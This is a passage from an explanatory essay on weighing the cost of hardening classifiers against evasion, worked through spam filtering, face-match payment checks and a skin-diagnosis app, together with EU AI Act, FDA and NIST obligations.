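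Phishing needs a separate calculation. Suppose 100 crafted phishing emails arrive each year, an ordinary error costs $1, and a delivered phishing email costs $1,000 on average, because a few lead to a stolen password or a false invoice. Although these emails are 400 times rarer than the advertisements, they would justify a loss of 8.9 points.

The company can reduce this figure without changing the filter. It could require a physical security key for logins and a phone call before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. If this cut the average loss from $1,000 to $50, the company would save up to $95,000 a year, and the accuracy worth giving up for a hardened filter would fall from 8.9 points to 0.5.

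The company should still make evasion harder where this costs little. It can keep scores out of email headers, check senders as well as wording, let employees report spam with one click, and choose a supplier that updates its filter often. Raff and colleagues recommend retraining so that an attack stops working before it becomes profitable, and they call quarterly retraining slow. Three months would give a spammer plenty of time to use a list of good words.

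Some advertisements still reach employees after these measures, and the head of IT can accept that risk. The remaining phishing risk needs a separate entry in the company's risk register (its list of risks, owners and treatments), with an owner who can also control how payments work. The company should review both entries if reports of delivered spam double within a month, if the supplier publishes or leaks its model, or if a language model begins to act on incoming email. In that last case, a delivered message could trigger an action before any employee reads it, and prompt injection would also become a risk.

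### Remote identity checks for payments

A payment company approves transfers by comparing a short video of the customer's face with a stored picture. Fraudsters can gain thousands of dollars from a false match. The company estimates that 1,000 of its million checks a year are attacks, and each successful attack costs $2,000. The most common ordinary error is refusing an honest customer, which costs $5 in staff time, so *k*, the ratio of the two costs, is 400.

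The first break-even formula would justify losing up to 28 points of accuracy. But it assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and almost none fool the hardened one. The company's tests show that attacks fool its current model 5% of the time. Hardening reduces this only to 4%, because most attackers use a convincing fake of the customer's face and not small changes to pixels. With these rates, the second formula gives

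z = 400 × 0.001 × (0.05 − 0.04) / 0.999 ≈ 0.004

The company should therefore give up at most 0.4 points. The available hardened model loses one point, so it would refuse about 10,000 additional honest customers.

The alternative is to add a second check. For the Chinese tax fraud, Raff and colleagues suggested giving each person a cryptographic key to prove their identity. The payment company stores a key on the customer's registered phone and limits transfers to new recipients to $500 for the first week. It expects these measures to stop 80% of the attacks that fool the face model and to reduce the loss from each of the others to $500. Helping the roughly 10,000 customers a year who lose or replace their phones will again cost $5 per customer.

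| Option | Successful attacks a year | Fraud losses | Extra cost of serving honest customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new control | 50 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Hardened model | 40 | $80,000 | $50,000 | $130,000 |
| Phone key and limit | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $55,000 |
| Both | 8 | $4,000 | $100,000 | $104,000 |

The phone key and limit are the best choice here. Once they are in place, hardening would save only another $1,000 a year in fraud. The result would change if most attackers used small pixel changes, so the company needs to know how the successful attacks work as well as how many there are.

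The expected residual loss is $5,000 a year, but a reusable trick could cause a much larger loss. Suppose a new tool fools the face model every time and fraudsters make 200 attempts a day. If the phone key still stops 80% of them, the company loses $20,000 a day, four times its expected annual loss. It can accept the residual risk only if staff would notice the increase and suspend automatic approval within about a day. It might also insure against larger losses.

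The company should reopen the decision if it raises the $500 limit, drops the phone key, or finds in an audit that more than 5% of attacks fool the face model. A tenfold rise in attempts is another reason, even if all of them fail, because it suggests that fraudsters expect to succeed.

### Accepting a risk that others bear

A company can easily justify accepting the risk that some spam will get past its filter, because its own employees delete it. Accepting a risk is harder to justify when the loss falls on someone outside the organisation, such as a patient or a person whose face a fraudster has copied.

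OWASP counts damage to people and society as harm, and by default it makes the organisation that builds and deploys a system responsible for its security. When several companies are involved, they should agree in writing who deals with which threat. If a supplier won't explain how it handles a risk, the customer can accept the risk, add its own protection or choose another supplier. OWASP does not settle when an organisation may accept a risk for people who had no part in the decision.

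At the least, the operator should count victims' losses in full. Suppose the payment company refuses to refund victims and spends only $100 of its own money on each successful attack. The 50 attacks then cost it $5,000 a year, so spending $50,000 on the phone key looks wasteful, although victims lose another $95,000. If the company promises to refund victims, it bears that loss itself and the phone key becomes worthwhile again. Even then, the company's accounts understate the harm because refunds don't cover the time and worry of proving a fraud.

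A refund can't make up for a missed melanoma, but the app's operator can tell users how often the app is wrong and remind them that they can see a doctor instead, which gives them some choice about the risk. It can also require approval from a doctor who isn't responsible for the app's sales. But notice and choice protect only people who use the service. A fraudster may impersonate someone who has never heard of the payment company and so can't have consented to its terms of use, which makes the case for limits and refunds stronger for payments.

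Hardening a model can also harm people. If it makes a skin classifier less accurate, for example, honest patients could be misdiagnosed. Whoever signs the decision should see how many people each choice would harm and should have the authority to delay or withdraw the product, which an engineer who can only adjust the threshold lacks.

### What European law requires

The law can also limit which risks an operator may accept. The main rule on evasion in the EU's AI Act is Article 15, which covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, these systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for inputs designed to make a model make a mistake.

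Article 15 requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which the law firm Lewis Silkin reads as an element of proportionality. It doesn't require hardening or set a minimum robust accuracy. A developer with a realistic threat model and test results should therefore find it easier to defend a decision not to harden than one who never considered evasion. The developer must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so customers can see part of the downside of hardening.

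The phrase "unauthorised third party" is open to interpretation. It clearly covers a fraudster using a stolen account, but it may not cover a registered customer who uploads a doctored picture. The later reference to inputs designed to cause mistakes applies regardless of who submits them, so a developer would be unwise to ignore dishonest customers.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them and set two dates:

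- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, credit checks, education and biometrics as examples.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

The dates are fixed, and Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on another extension. But a system already on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

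*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reported critics' objections while legislators were still negotiating the change. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the law indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, said the delay gave companies an incentive to launch risky systems early. The rule might also discourage operators from replacing a weak model with a hardened one if the replacement counted as a significant change, which would bring the whole system under the Act.

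The three systems would probably fall under different rules. If the skin app is a medical device that an outside body must assess, it is high-risk and the 2028 date would apply. Its duties under Article 15 could narrow, because the European Union has told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where product laws already give equal protection. Spam filtering is not among the high-risk areas that Legal 500 describes.

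The identity check is harder to classify. A plain identity check is probably outside the high-risk rules, even though it faces the most determined evaders of the three. Annex III lists biometrics, but the 2026 regulation's codes for biometric systems cover remote identification, sorting people into categories and recognising emotions, and none covers confirming that a customer is who they claim to be. Other laws on payments and data protection may still apply, and the company's potential losses are a good reason to protect the check regardless.

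### American medical devices and NIST guidance

In the United States, software that examines a patient's picture for signs of disease generally counts as a medical device. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers of internet-connected devices to plan how to find and fix security weaknesses, and to give regulators reasonable assurance that a device is secure. The section doesn't mention evasion, but the Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices lists it among the threats that manufacturers should consider. The draft isn't binding, but the skin app's manufacturer could use the same threat model and tests to answer the regulator's questions.

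In the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it can tolerate. NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which covers AI systems of all kinds, lists the same four treatments as OWASP and recommends that organisations document the residual risks to the customers who acquire a system and to the people who use it. The payment company's record would include the ten successful attacks it still expects each year, the $500 limit that keeps each loss small, and the name of the person who can suspend automatic approval.
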